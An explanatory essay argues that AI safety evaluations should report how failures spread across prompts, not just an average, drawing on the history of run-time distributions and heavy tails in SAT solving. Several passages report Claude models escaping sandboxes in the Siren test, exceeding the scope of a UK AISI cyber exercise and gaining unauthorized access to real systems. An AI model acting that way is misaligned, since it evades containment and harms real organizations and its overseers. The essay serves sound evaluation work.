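# Evaluating AI safety behavior as a distribution over inputs instead of an average score

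## What an average safety score leaves out

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something that its developers or users do not want, such as helping with a weapon or entering a computer without permission. The tester runs the model on a collection of prompts or simulated situations, judges the responses and publishes a score, which is usually a single number, the percentage of tests the model failed. One review alone covered 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts that different testers can reuse.

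Very different patterns of failure can produce the same average safety score. Computer scientists who test search algorithms had the same problem with average running times from the 1970s on, and by the 1990s some were studying the whole distribution of running times. Some people who test language models have recently begun to do the same with failures.

### A rate of 3.1%

A recent sandbox test shows the problem with an average safety score. Many AI models now work as agents, running commands and editing files on a computer. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in an escape test of more than 1,800 scenarios, this model used material from outside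 its sandbox 3.1% of the time. The older Mythos 5 did so 39% of the time.

Suppose each of 1,800 scenarios is run once and the model fails in 3.1% of them, or about 56. Those 56 scenarios might cause a failure every time while the other 1,744 are safe, or every scenario might carry the same 3.1% risk. The published rate would be the same in both cases, but a second run would distinguish them. If the failures are concentrated, the same 56 scenarios will fail again. If the risk is even, about 56 scenarios will fail, but only one or two of them (1,800 × 0.031², or 1.7) will also have failed in the first run.

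Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) provides some evidence from a separate sandbox test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful just outside. Faisal reports that when Anthropic removed deadlines and warnings about cost from the scenarios, the rate of reaching outside moved by at most 6 percentage points. In five of six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the company removed text that granted wide control of the machine or asked for a thorough, documented search. So the risk differs a good deal between scenarios, and an average over scenarios with and without that text doesn't give the rate for either group.

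### The terms

An *instance* is one test input, either a problem given to an algorithm or a prompt or scenario given to a model. The *input distribution* is the rule, stated or implied, by which test or real prompts arise. A *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. For a fixed prompt *x*, the *per-prompt failure probability* *p(x)* is the chance that the grader counts one sampled response as a failure.

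Each prompt *x* has its own failure probability *p(x)*, so a model has a distribution of failure probabilities. The *mean* μ is the average of *p(x)* over the input distribution. A *quantile* is the failure probability that a stated share of prompts does not exceed. If the 99% quantile is 0.02, for example, then for 99% of prompts, the model fails at most 2% of the time. The *survival function* *S(t)* is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds *t*.

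A simple identity connects the mean to the survival function:

μ = ∫₀¹ *S(t)* d*t*

The mean failure probability equals the area under the survival function, which gives the fraction of prompts whose failure probability exceeds each threshold *t*. A prompt with failure probability 0.3 exceeds every threshold from 0 up to 0.3, a range of length 0.3, and averaging these lengths over all prompts gives the area. The same mean can therefore come from a few prompts that fail often or from many that fail rarely.

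### Two sources of randomness

The result of a safety test depends on chance both when the tester draws a prompt from the input distribution and when the model samples a response. Language models normally pick each piece of text at random from weighted options, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If every run had the same chance of failure, that chance is an estimated 21%,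 with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%. At that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing no failure in one run and a 31% chance of seeing none in five.

The two sources also contribute separately to the error in a measured rate. If a tester draws *m* prompts independently and samples *k* responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

Var(*p*)/*m* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*mk*)

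where E means the average over the input distribution. The term Var(*p*)/*m* comes from the draw of prompts, and the other term comes from the sampling of responses. Taking more responses per prompt shrinks only the sampling term. If a few prompts carry most of the risk, the tester needs more prompts.

With one response per prompt, the two terms add up to μ(1 − μ)/*m* however the failures are spread across prompts. Each result is a failure with probability μ, so the total count has the same distribution for a model that reliably fails on a few prompts as for one with the same μ and a small chance of failing on every prompt. No analysis of the total can tell these models apart, so the tester has to sample the same prompts again.

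### Two models with the same mean

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. Model A fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 999. Both have a mean failure rate of 0.1%.

If we sample 1,000 responses to every prompt, or a million per model, the chance that Model A never fails on a given prompt is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. Model A therefore fails at least once on about 63% of the prompts. Model B fails on only 0.1% of them, the single bad prompt.

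| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Median per-prompt failure probability | 0.001 | 0 |
| Highest per-prompt failure probability | 0.001 | 1 |
| Expected failures in a million responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts with at least one failure | about 632 | 1 |
| Failures on the worst prompt, out of 1,000 | most likely 5 or 6 | 1,000 |

Model A's survival function is 1 up to a threshold of 0.001 and then drops to zero, while Model B's stays at 0.001 until the threshold reaches 1. The areas under the two curves are equal, so the two models have the same average. Quantiles can also miss the bad prompt, since even Model B's 99.9% quantile is zero and only the maximum reveals it.

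The difference matters for anyone who tests on a subset. If the tester picks 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random and samples 1,000 responses to each, Model A produces about 100 failures, and its measured failure rate is close to the truth. There is a 90% chance that the subset misses Model B's bad prompt, which gives the model a perfect score. Otherwise its measured rate is 1%, ten times too high, and even sampling a million responses per prompt would not correct either error.

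The two models also need different fixes. B's developer has to find one prompt and fix whatever causes the failure there, while A's developer has to lower a risk that is present on every prompt. A user who discovers B's bad prompt can get the harmful response whenever they like.

### What a clean test can rule out

Sometimes a test turns up no failures at all. The true rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation known as the rule of three puts a limit on it. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and solve:

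(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound. Any true rate above it would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. (It does not follow that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound; that would require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.)

Three thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, a service that answers a billion queries would produce a million failures. The test would also probably miss a much lower rate. If the model fails once in a million responses, 3,000 trials will show no failures 99.7% of the time, but a billion queries would still produce about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

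Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries every day. It extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompts in a large deployment.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean responses came from three prompts, with 1,000 responses to each. They count as 3,000 trials for a model like A, which fails at the same rate on every prompt, but as only three trials for a model like B, one per prompt. The approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), is 63%. The test therefore could not rule out a model that always fails on more than half of all prompts.

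### Which inputs, and which grader

A mean score can also depend on the mix of prompts. Changing the mix doesn't affect Model A's mean, since every prompt carries the same risk, but it can greatly change Model B's. If the bad prompt makes up one in 1,000 test inputs but one in ten million real queries, a billion real queries would produce 100 failures, compared with the million expected from the test score. If word of the prompt spreads among users, the test score could instead underestimate the number of failures.

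Published failure rates vary greatly with the inputs. For one class of unwanted behavior, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that in scenarios re-creating real security incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions was 82%, and roughly 31–33% with the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures concern different behaviors, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, prompts that resemble a known accident ought to produce far more failures than ordinary work does. According to Faisal, Anthropic similarly warns that Siren measures behavior under pressure, not how often escapes happen in real use.

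The choice of denominator can matter as much as the count of failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in all, or one in 120 million. Neither fraction is a failure rate for ordinary use, and most of the larger collection had little bearing on the question, because an automated first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts.

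The number of incidents found also depends heavily on how they are detected. In the same search, the first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident.

Graders can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Faisal reports that in Siren, the newest Claude models reached outside their sandboxes in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Under a stricter definition, which counted only uses of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. When failures are rare, a grader's mistakes can outnumber them. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven flagged responses are harmless.

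### When the mean is the right number

For some decisions, the mean is enough. The expected number of failures in *N* queries is *N*μ, however the failures are distributed over prompts. A company deciding how many people to hire to handle complaints about bad responses can treat Models A and B alike, because each produces about 1,000 failures per million queries as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

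Means are also good for comparing models if they come with error bars. With one run per scenario, the standard error of a measured rate is √(μ(1 − μ)/*n*). For 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios, this is 0.41 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 2.3% to 3.9%. In the same escape test, Faisal lists 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is too close to 3.1% for this calculation to separate the two models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 5.1%, differs from 3.1% by about three standard errors. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 3.1% and Mythos 5's 39%. We can therefore conclude that the newer Mythos leaves its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 on scenarios of this kind, even without knowing any per-prompt probabilities.

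An average also takes fewer runs to estimate than a distribution does. Running 1,800 scenarios 100 times each takes 180,000 runs. If the tester only wants the mean, and a new prompt takes no more work than another response to an old one, the variance formula above implies that the most precise estimate comes from using each run on a different prompt. That design reveals the least about how failures are distributed, so a tester with a fixed number of runs has to choose between a more precise average and a clearer view of the distribution.

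Testers who repeat prompts need to calculate the error bar from the prompts, not the pooled responses. Suppose that 0.1% of a very large pool of prompts always fail and the rest never do, and that a tester samples 100 prompts ten times each. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, but the correct value is 0.32.

The other two conditions are harder to meet. The test prompts must resemble the prompts the model will receive in use, or *N*μ will give the wrong number of failures. The failures must also be roughly equal in harm, because a thousand rude replies and a thousand working recipes for a poison give the same mean. When a single failure can outweigh all the others, a measure such as expected shortfall, the average loss over a specified share of the worst cases (for example, the worst 1%), is better suited to the decision.

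## From average run times to run-time distributions, 1976 to 1998

Computer scientists judge a search algorithm largely by how long it takes to find an answer, but that time can vary widely between problems of the same size. In 1976 John Rice proposed choosing an algorithm for each problem based on that problem's measurable features, but researchers commonly continued to compare algorithms by their average running time over a set of test problems. Work on the satisfiability problem showed that the test problems can be unusually easy and that averaging can produce a pattern that holds for no single problem.

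The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a list of conditions, called clauses, can all be true at once. Each clause joins true-or-false variables or their negations, known as literals, with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂". The four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" have no solution, because each of the four possible assignments of true and false to the variables makes one of them false. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, far too many to try. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for SAT.

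### Random formulas that were too easy

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a typical instance takes to solve. In 1979 Goldberg studied this question for the Davis–Putnam procedure, a standard search method for SAT. The procedure sets a variable to true, deletes every clause this satisfies and removes the false literals from the remaining clauses. If a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true. If a clause loses its last literal, the procedure backs up and tries another value.

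Goldberg calculated the average running time over random formulas in which each literal had a fixed chance of entering each clause. For almost all settings of the model, the average grew no faster than a power of the formula's size. According to Zdeborová's thesis *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008), some computer scientists in the 1980s therefore thought that NP-complete problems were easy on average and that hard instances were difficult to find.

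The reason turned out to be the formulas themselves. Franco and Paull (1983), in *Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem*, studied the same procedure and the role of the instance distribution. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems*, Franco (1984) describes two trivial programs for solving formulas of Goldberg's kind. One guesses assignments at random until it finds one that satisfies the formula. The other looks for an empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be satisfied. Outside a narrow range of settings, one or the other almost always determines whether a large formula can be satisfied.

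If a formula has 1,000 clauses with an average of three literals each, about 50 of the clauses (a fraction e⁻³) are empty, so the formula has no solution. If the average is 20 literals, a random assignment makes a given clause false with probability e⁻¹⁰, so it satisfies all 1,000 clauses about 96% of the time. Goldberg's average was correct, but random guessing would also have done well on many of the same formulas. The result therefore gave little information about how the Davis–Putnam procedure would perform on harder formulas.

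Franco also studied formulas in which every clause has the same number of literals, each on a different variable. No clause can be empty, and a random assignment almost never satisfies a large formula. It satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 430 such clauses with probability (7/8)⁴³⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵. Franco already noted in a 1984 report that these formulas are hardest when about half of them have a solution. In experiments with three literals per clause, that happened at about four clauses per variable.

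### The hard region near 4.3 clauses per variable

Eight years later, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque used large-scale experiments to show how to generate hard random formulas in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992). They fixed the clause length and varied the ratio of clauses to variables. With three literals per clause, the median running time of a Davis–Putnam solver was low at small ratios, peaked near 4.3 and then fell again. The share of formulas with a solution dropped from nearly all to nearly none around the same ratio. Later work put this threshold at 4.267 for very large three-literal formulas. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor had found a similar pattern in graph coloring in 1991.

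A formula with few clauses usually has many solutions, so the search soon finds one. With many clauses, a few choices are enough to produce a contradiction, and the solver can discard whole branches early. Near the threshold, the solver can spend a long time extending a partial assignment before it finds a contradiction.

Even here an average can mislead. A random three-literal formula with *N* variables and *M* clauses has, on average, 2ᴺ(7/8)ᴹ solutions. For 100 variables and 430 clauses, the mean is about 147,000, although roughly half of such formulas have no solution, because formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull it up. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, the mean falls toward zero as formulas grow, so almost no large formula beyond that ratio has a solution, but the actual threshold is well below it.

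Researchers could do this kind of mapping because they could generate as many random formulas as they wanted. Crawford and Auton needed several million for their experiments, published in 1996. In 1994 Gent and Walsh found the same rise and fall in median difficulty for several other classes of formula, some with clauses of mixed lengths. They also found a region where difficulty varied greatly between formulas. A median does not show this variation, which later work on heavy-tailed run times helped to explain.

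The hard region is also narrow. According to *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*, experiments by Crawford and Auton and by Selman, Mitchell and Levesque showed that difficulty is very low below the threshold, rises steeply at it and falls quickly above it. A solver's average time on random formulas therefore depends heavily on which ratios the tester includes and in what proportions. A test set spread evenly over ratios from 1 to 10 would consist mostly of comparatively easy formulas.

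### Hooker's complaint about algorithm races

Hard random formulas quickly became important benchmarks, but choosing the right ratio doesn't make a formula resemble a practical problem. The operations researcher John Hooker thought the whole way of testing algorithms was at fault. In *Needed* (Hooker, 1994), he argued that mathematical results about worst and average cases seldom show how well an algorithm will work in practice. Average-case results usually assume a distribution of random problems unlike the problems people need to solve.

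The label "NP-complete" isn't much help in judging how hard typical instances are, as Hooker illustrates with an artificial class of problems. The class combines every problem in NP that a fast algorithm can solve with a small, special set of traveling salesman problems that is NP-complete on its own. The combined class is still NP-complete, even though it contains all those easy problems. To call traveling salesman problems hard in general, we also need an empirical finding about a distribution, namely that most ways of generating large ones produce hard instances.

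Researchers mostly got their empirical findings from benchmark sets, and *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) compared the resulting studies to "track meets". An investigator races a new algorithm against the old ones on the accepted problems and publishes if it wins. Test problems typically enter the literature in a paper that introduces an algorithm, and the paper would probably not have appeared if the algorithm had done badly on them. The collection is therefore biased toward problems that existing algorithms can solve. Once it is standard, it favors new algorithms that resemble the earlier ones. An algorithm with different strengths does poorly on it, and its inventor may never publish.

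This selection can happen without dishonesty. Hooker doesn't measure how strong it was, and the argument rests mainly on the incentives for publishing. Other difficulties were easier to see. Programmers tune their own code more carefully than a competitor's, and a new method may have to compete with commercial software developed over decades. Hooker cites a suggestion by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that interior point methods, an important approach to linear programming, might have looked too unpromising to pursue if they had been introduced a couple of years later, after the older competing method had improved.

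A race also doesn't show why the winner won, because the competing programs differ in many ways at once. Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead. In one study of SAT solvers, Hooker and Vinay tested two theories of what makes a good rule for choosing which variable to set next. One was that good rules keep the remaining formula as likely as possible to have a solution, and the other was that they simplify it as much as possible. The experiments contradicted predictions from the first theory and matched those from the second. The solvers were slower than the best published ones, which would have put them at a disadvantage in a race, but they were deliberately kept plain, which made the effect of the rule easier to isolate.

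The same approach applies to the choice of instances. Because any benchmark set can be criticized as unrepresentative, Hooker proposed generating problems that vary in known ways, such as size, density and whether a solution exists, and measuring performance for each combination. The clause-to-variable ratio is one such characteristic, but practical SAT problems with the same ratio vary greatly in difficulty. Some of the structures that cause this variation are so rare among random formulas that a random test set may not contain them.

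Hooker's design still takes an average within each combination. If the algorithm makes random choices, or the problems in a group differ in ways that nobody thought to control, the average can hide a lot of variation.

### Running the same instance many times

Hoos and Stützle (1998), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, proposed measuring the whole distribution of running times for each instance separately. A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices, so its running time on a fixed instance varies, but any solution it returns is correct. Many local search methods for SAT are Las Vegas algorithms that start from a random assignment and keep changing the values of variables until every clause is true. A run may finish almost at once or take a long time. Some methods can also get stuck permanently, so their chance of success stays below 1 even with unlimited time.

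What we need to know about such an algorithm depends on how we'll use it. If there is no time limit, as in an overnight calculation, the mean running time may be enough. A robot that must act within a tenth of a second needs the probability that the algorithm finishes by then, and Hoos and Stützle call the mean "basically meaningless" in that situation. In other uses a solution gradually loses value with delay. They describe this with a utility function *U(t)*, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to a solution found at time *t*. A fixed time limit is the special case in which *U* drops from 1 to 0 at the limit. To calculate the expected value for any choice of *U*, we need the *run-time distribution*, which gives for every time *t* the probability that the algorithm has finished:

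*F(t)* = P(*RT* ≤ *t*)

where *RT* is the running time on that one instance. The survival function from the previous section is its complement, 1 − *F(t)*.

To estimate the curve, the tester runs the algorithm *n* times on the same instance, with a very high limit on the length of each run, and records how many steps each successful run took. The estimate at *i* steps is

*F̂(i)* = (number of runs that succeeded within *i* steps)/*n*

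The denominator includes the runs that never succeeded, so the curve levels off below 1 if some runs get stuck. Hoos and Stützle recommend counting steps instead of seconds because step counts don't depend on the computer. The method takes little more computing than a stable estimate of the mean for the same instance, which also requires many runs. The tester mainly has to keep the individual results.

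The method is now in textbooks. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* suggests about 100 runs for a rough curve and 1,000 for a reasonably accurate one. Where the true success probability is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 1.6 with 1,000. The textbook also points out that the mean run time is arbitrary when some runs fail. If the tester leaves out the failures, the algorithm with the best mean is one that guesses once and stops, because its rare successes are very quick.

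A common correction adds the time lost in failed runs. If *k* of *n* runs succeed before a cutoff *t*ₘₐₓ, the estimated mean is

(average time of the successful runs) + *t*ₘₐₓ(*n* − *k*)/*k*

The factor (*n* − *k*)/*k* is the number of failed runs per success. If 80 of 100 runs succeed after an average of 20 seconds and the other 20 run into a 60-second cutoff, the estimate is 20 + 60 × 20/80, or 35 seconds. This is sensible for someone who restarts the algorithm every 60 seconds, but the estimate can be quite different with another cutoff.

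### 10,000, 1,100 or 460 seconds

Suppose an algorithm takes 100 seconds on average to solve an instance, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds. Hoos and Stützle show that how long we should let it run to have a 99% chance of a solution depends on what else we know.

If we know only the mean, we can use Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative. The chance that the running time exceeds *t* is at most 100/*t*. Setting this to 0.01 gives

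*t* = 100/0.01 = 10,000 seconds

With the standard deviation as well, we can use Chebyshev's inequality. It limits the chance of landing at least a distance *d* from the mean to 100²/*d*². For a chance of 0.01, *d* is 1,000 seconds, and so

*t* = 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 seconds

If we also know that the running times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of still running after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/100), and

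*t* = 100 × ln 100 ≈ 460 seconds

The two inequalities give times that suffice for every distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation, and most distributions need much less. But the exponential figure is safe only if the running times are exponential. Consider an algorithm that finishes in about 86 seconds 98% of the time and takes 800 seconds otherwise. Its mean and standard deviation are also 100 seconds. If we stop it after 460 seconds, it fails 2% of the time, twice as often as we intended. It needs 800 seconds to finish 99% of the time.

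Hoos and Stützle had evidence that the exponential curve fits the running times of some good local search algorithms. They ran WSAT, then among the best, on a hard random formula near the threshold, and the results passed a statistical test for an exponential distribution. When running times are exponentially distributed, a run's chance of success in the next 100 steps is the same however long it has already lasted, so restarting neither helps nor hurts. Ten computers that each run the algorithm independently for a tenth of the time have the same chance of finding a solution as one computer that runs it for the full time.

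The shape of the curve can also show when someone has set an algorithm badly. GSAT with random walk, another local search method, has a setting for how often it makes a random move. Hoos and Stützle ran it 200 times at each of several values. At the best value the running times were exponential. With too many random moves they remained exponential, but every success probability took longer to reach by the same factor. With too few, the distribution changed to a Weibull curve,

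*F(x)* = 1 − 2^(−(*x*/*m*)^α), with α < 1

where *m* is the median. Setting α = 1 gives the exponential curve, for which a 99% chance of success takes 6.6 times the median. If α were 0.5, it would take 44 times the median. The loss from too few random moves is thus much greater for someone who needs near-certainty than for someone content with a 50% chance, which a comparison of medians would miss.

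### When the curves cross

Two algorithms are easy to compare if one has at least as high a success probability at every time limit and a higher one at some, but often neither does. In an example from Hoos and Stützle, a quick algorithm and a steady one worked on the same SAT instance. The quick algorithm was ahead at first, but its success probability never rose much above 9% because most of its runs got stuck. The steady algorithm overtook it at about 120 steps and continued to improve. A tester who stopped every run after 100 steps would have picked the quick algorithm, even though the steady one was more likely to succeed within 1,000 steps.

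The tester can also use the full curves to decide when to restart an algorithm. The quick algorithm fails in some 91% of long runs, but most of its successes come early, so it makes sense to stop it and start again. Hoos and Stützle found that the best cutoff was about 57 steps. A single run of that length succeeds only about 5% of the time, but repeated short runs gave an exponential curve with a median of 744 steps, about 24% faster than the steady algorithm.

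Restarts don't always reverse the ranking. For a similar pair of algorithms, the curves crossed at about 420 steps. Restarting the quick algorithm about every 170 steps kept it ahead until about 500 steps, but the steady one was ahead after that, so the right choice still depended on the time available. The tester needs both curves to find the cutoff and the crossing point, because neither can be worked out from the two mean running times.

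### A best cutoff that no instance has

Each of these curves describes one instance. Researchers usually tested an algorithm on a set of instances and averaged the results, which can create a pattern that appears in none of them.

Hoos and Stützle generated 100 random formulas, each with 100 variables, 430 clauses and at least one solution, and ran WSAT 1,000 times on each. The median number of steps varied enormously between formulas, especially among the hardest 10%. On individual formulas of this kind, running times were roughly exponentially distributed, so no cutoff was better than any other. But the average of the 100 run-time distributions rose quickly and then flattened, as though runs were getting stuck, and appeared to have a best cutoff at about 750 steps.

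A hypothetical test with two instances shows how this happens. Each instance gets half of the runs. Running times are exponentially distributed on both, with a median of 100 steps for the easy instance and 10,000 for the hard one.

| | Easy instance | Hard instance | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first 500 steps | 96.9% | 3.4% | 50.1% |
| Chance of success in the next 500 steps, if still unsolved | 96.9% | 3.4% | 6.3% |

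The chance stays constant on each instance but falls from 50.1% to 6.3% in the combined figures, because nearly all the runs still going after 500 steps are on the hard instance. Restarting a run on the hard instance doesn't help, since a fresh run has the same 3.4% chance as the old one. A restart would bring back the 50% chance only if it came with a new, randomly chosen instance. Someone who saw only the combined figures might wrongly conclude that long runs get stuck and that a restart alone would bring back the 50% chance.

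The apparent best cutoff is meaningful to someone who wants to solve as many instances as possible and will abandon the hard ones. Hoos and Stützle considered this goal questionable, because people who test on a range of instances normally want to know about the hard ones too. Averaging would mislead less if all the instances in a set had nearly the same curve, but Hoos and Stützle knew of no sufficiently complex random SAT or constraint problems for which this was true.

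The trouble comes from mixing the algorithm's randomness with the random choice of instances. A similar mixture arises when testers repeat prompts to a language model. Hoos and Stützle instead estimate a separate curve for each instance and then study how the curves vary over the set. A tester can form a hypothesis on one instance, such as that its running times are exponentially distributed, and check it on many others. The distribution of median running times then shows how much the instances differ in difficulty.

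This takes a lot of computation for a large set, since 1,000 runs on each of 100 formulas come to 100,000 runs. It also leaves the far end of each curve uncertain. In a sample of 200 runs, like those for the GSAT settings, only about two should lie beyond the 99% point. A statistical test on such a sample can support an exponential curve for the bulk of the runs, but it gives very little evidence about the slowest 1%.

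## Heavy tails in search times, 1997 to 2009

With some solvers, the slowest 1% of runs largely determines the average. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and several coauthors found individual problem instances on which the average search time kept changing however many runs they added. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) described such times with distributions that have no finite mean. They believed they were the first to find these distributions in a purely computational setting.

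### An average that never settled

The solvers were backtrack searches, a family that includes the Davis–Putnam procedure. When such a solver ranks two variables equally, it normally applies a fixed rule, such as taking the lower-numbered one. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) broke these ties at random, so each run on an instance could take a different path. For solvers that rarely produced ties, they treated all choices within a set percentage of the top score as equal. The randomized solver kept a record of what it had tried, so it could still prove that an instance had no solution.

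One test problem was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Gomes and colleagues ran a solver 10,000 times on a table with 11 rows and 30% of its cells filled in. The median run needed one backtrack, a return to an earlier choice after a dead end, but 0.5% of runs were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. Those runs alone put the average at 500 or more. The average over the first *n* runs fluctuated as *n* grew and never settled. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after a million, so the average was at least 50,000.

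These results helped to explain why some formulas took far longer to solve than similar ones, as Gent and Walsh, among others, had found earlier. When Gomes and colleagues randomized the solver, some runs solved such instances quickly. The difficulty came partly from an unlucky match between the instance and the solver's fixed order of choices. Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) point out in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* that we can think of a deterministic solver's time as the time of a single run of a randomized one. A benchmark that records one time per instance can therefore make an instance look hard because of one bad run.

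### When the mean and variance are infinite

A quantity *X* has a *heavy tail* if, for large *x*,

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*^(−α)

where *C* and α are positive constants and α is at most about 2. (Some authors use the term for any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential one.) A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 0.5, making *x* ten times larger cuts the probability only by a factor of 3.2, no matter how large *x* already is. For comparison, a standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, but a standard Cauchy variable, which has α = 1, does so 6% of the time.

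The mean of a running time is the area under its survival function, just as it was for failure probabilities. Between 1 and some large limit *T*, a power-law tail with α ≠ 1 contributes

∫₁ᵀ *Cx*^(−α) d*x* = *C*(*T*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

If α is below 1, the area grows without limit as *T* increases. If α equals 1, the area is *C* ln *T*, which also grows without limit. So there is no finite mean when α is at most 1. The variance depends on the average of *X*², which equals the area under 2*x*P(*X* > *x*). That area is infinite when α is at most 2.

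The running average climbs because experiments with more runs include increasingly extreme ones. The longest of *n* runs is typically close to the value that one run in *n* exceeds, which is (*Cn*)^(1/α). With α = 0.5, this grows as *n*². The longest run's contribution to the average is its length divided by *n*, which grows in proportion to *n*, so ten times as many runs typically produce an average ten times as high.

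With α = 1.5 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error is useless. The error in the average shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/3) instead of *n*^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as many runs instead of four.

An average failure rate can't grow like this, because every failure probability lies between 0 and 1. The number of attempts before a first failure and the harm a failure causes have no upper limit.

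### From a running average to an exponent

The easiest check for a heavy tail is to plot the average of the first *n* runs against *n*. Sudden jumps that continue late in the experiment suggest a heavy tail, but a light-tailed distribution with rare, slow runs can also produce them.

A survival plot with logarithmic scales on both axes is more informative. For each time *x*, the tester plots the share of runs that took longer than *x*. Taking logarithms of the power law gives

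ln P(*X* > *x*) ≈ ln *C* − α ln *x*

which is a straight line with slope −α. An exponential tail bends downward more and more steeply. Gomes and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated random walks, each moving one step left or right at random until it returned to its starting point. Theory gives α = 0.5 for the return time. Half of the walks returned within two steps, while 1% took more than 5,000, and the plotted tail was nearly straight with the right slope.

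The *Hill estimator* calculates α directly from the largest values. The tester picks a threshold *x*ₘᵢₙ and takes the *k* observations above it:

α̂ = *k* / Σ ln(*xᵢ*/*x*ₘᵢₙ)

This is the exponent that makes the observed values most likely, assuming that they follow a power law above the threshold. Suppose the four longest runs took 1,000, 400, 200 and 100 steps and the threshold is 50. Then

Σ ln(*xᵢ*/50) = ln 20 + ln 8 + ln 4 + ln 2 ≈ 7.15

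α̂ = 4/7.15 ≈ 0.56

Four points are too few to establish the infinite mean that this estimate implies. The standard error is about α̂/√*k*, or 0.28, by the formula in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), where α describes the probability density and is larger by one than the α used here. An exact 95% interval for α runs from 0.15 to 1.23, so the mean could well be finite. Raising the threshold to 100 leaves three values and changes the estimate to 0.68.

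The data may not come from a power law. An exponential distribution that starts at 50 and has a mean of 425 makes these four values about four times as likely as the best power law does. The Hill estimator still returns 0.56 because it finds the best exponent whether or not a power law describes the data well.

Gomes and colleagues had far more data, but they usually stopped runs at a million backtracks, so they had to adapt the estimator to handle unfinished runs. Their version adds each unfinished run to the sum as though it had ended at the longest finished time, but does not count it in *k*. If a fifth run in our example were still going at 1,000 steps, the estimate would fall to 4/(7.15 + 3.00), or 0.39. They fitted the estimator to roughly the slowest 30% of each sample.

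| Instance | Runs | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Latin square, 11 rows, 30% filled | 9,731 | 0.466 |
| Latin square, 15 rows, 30% filled | 10,000 | 0.319 |
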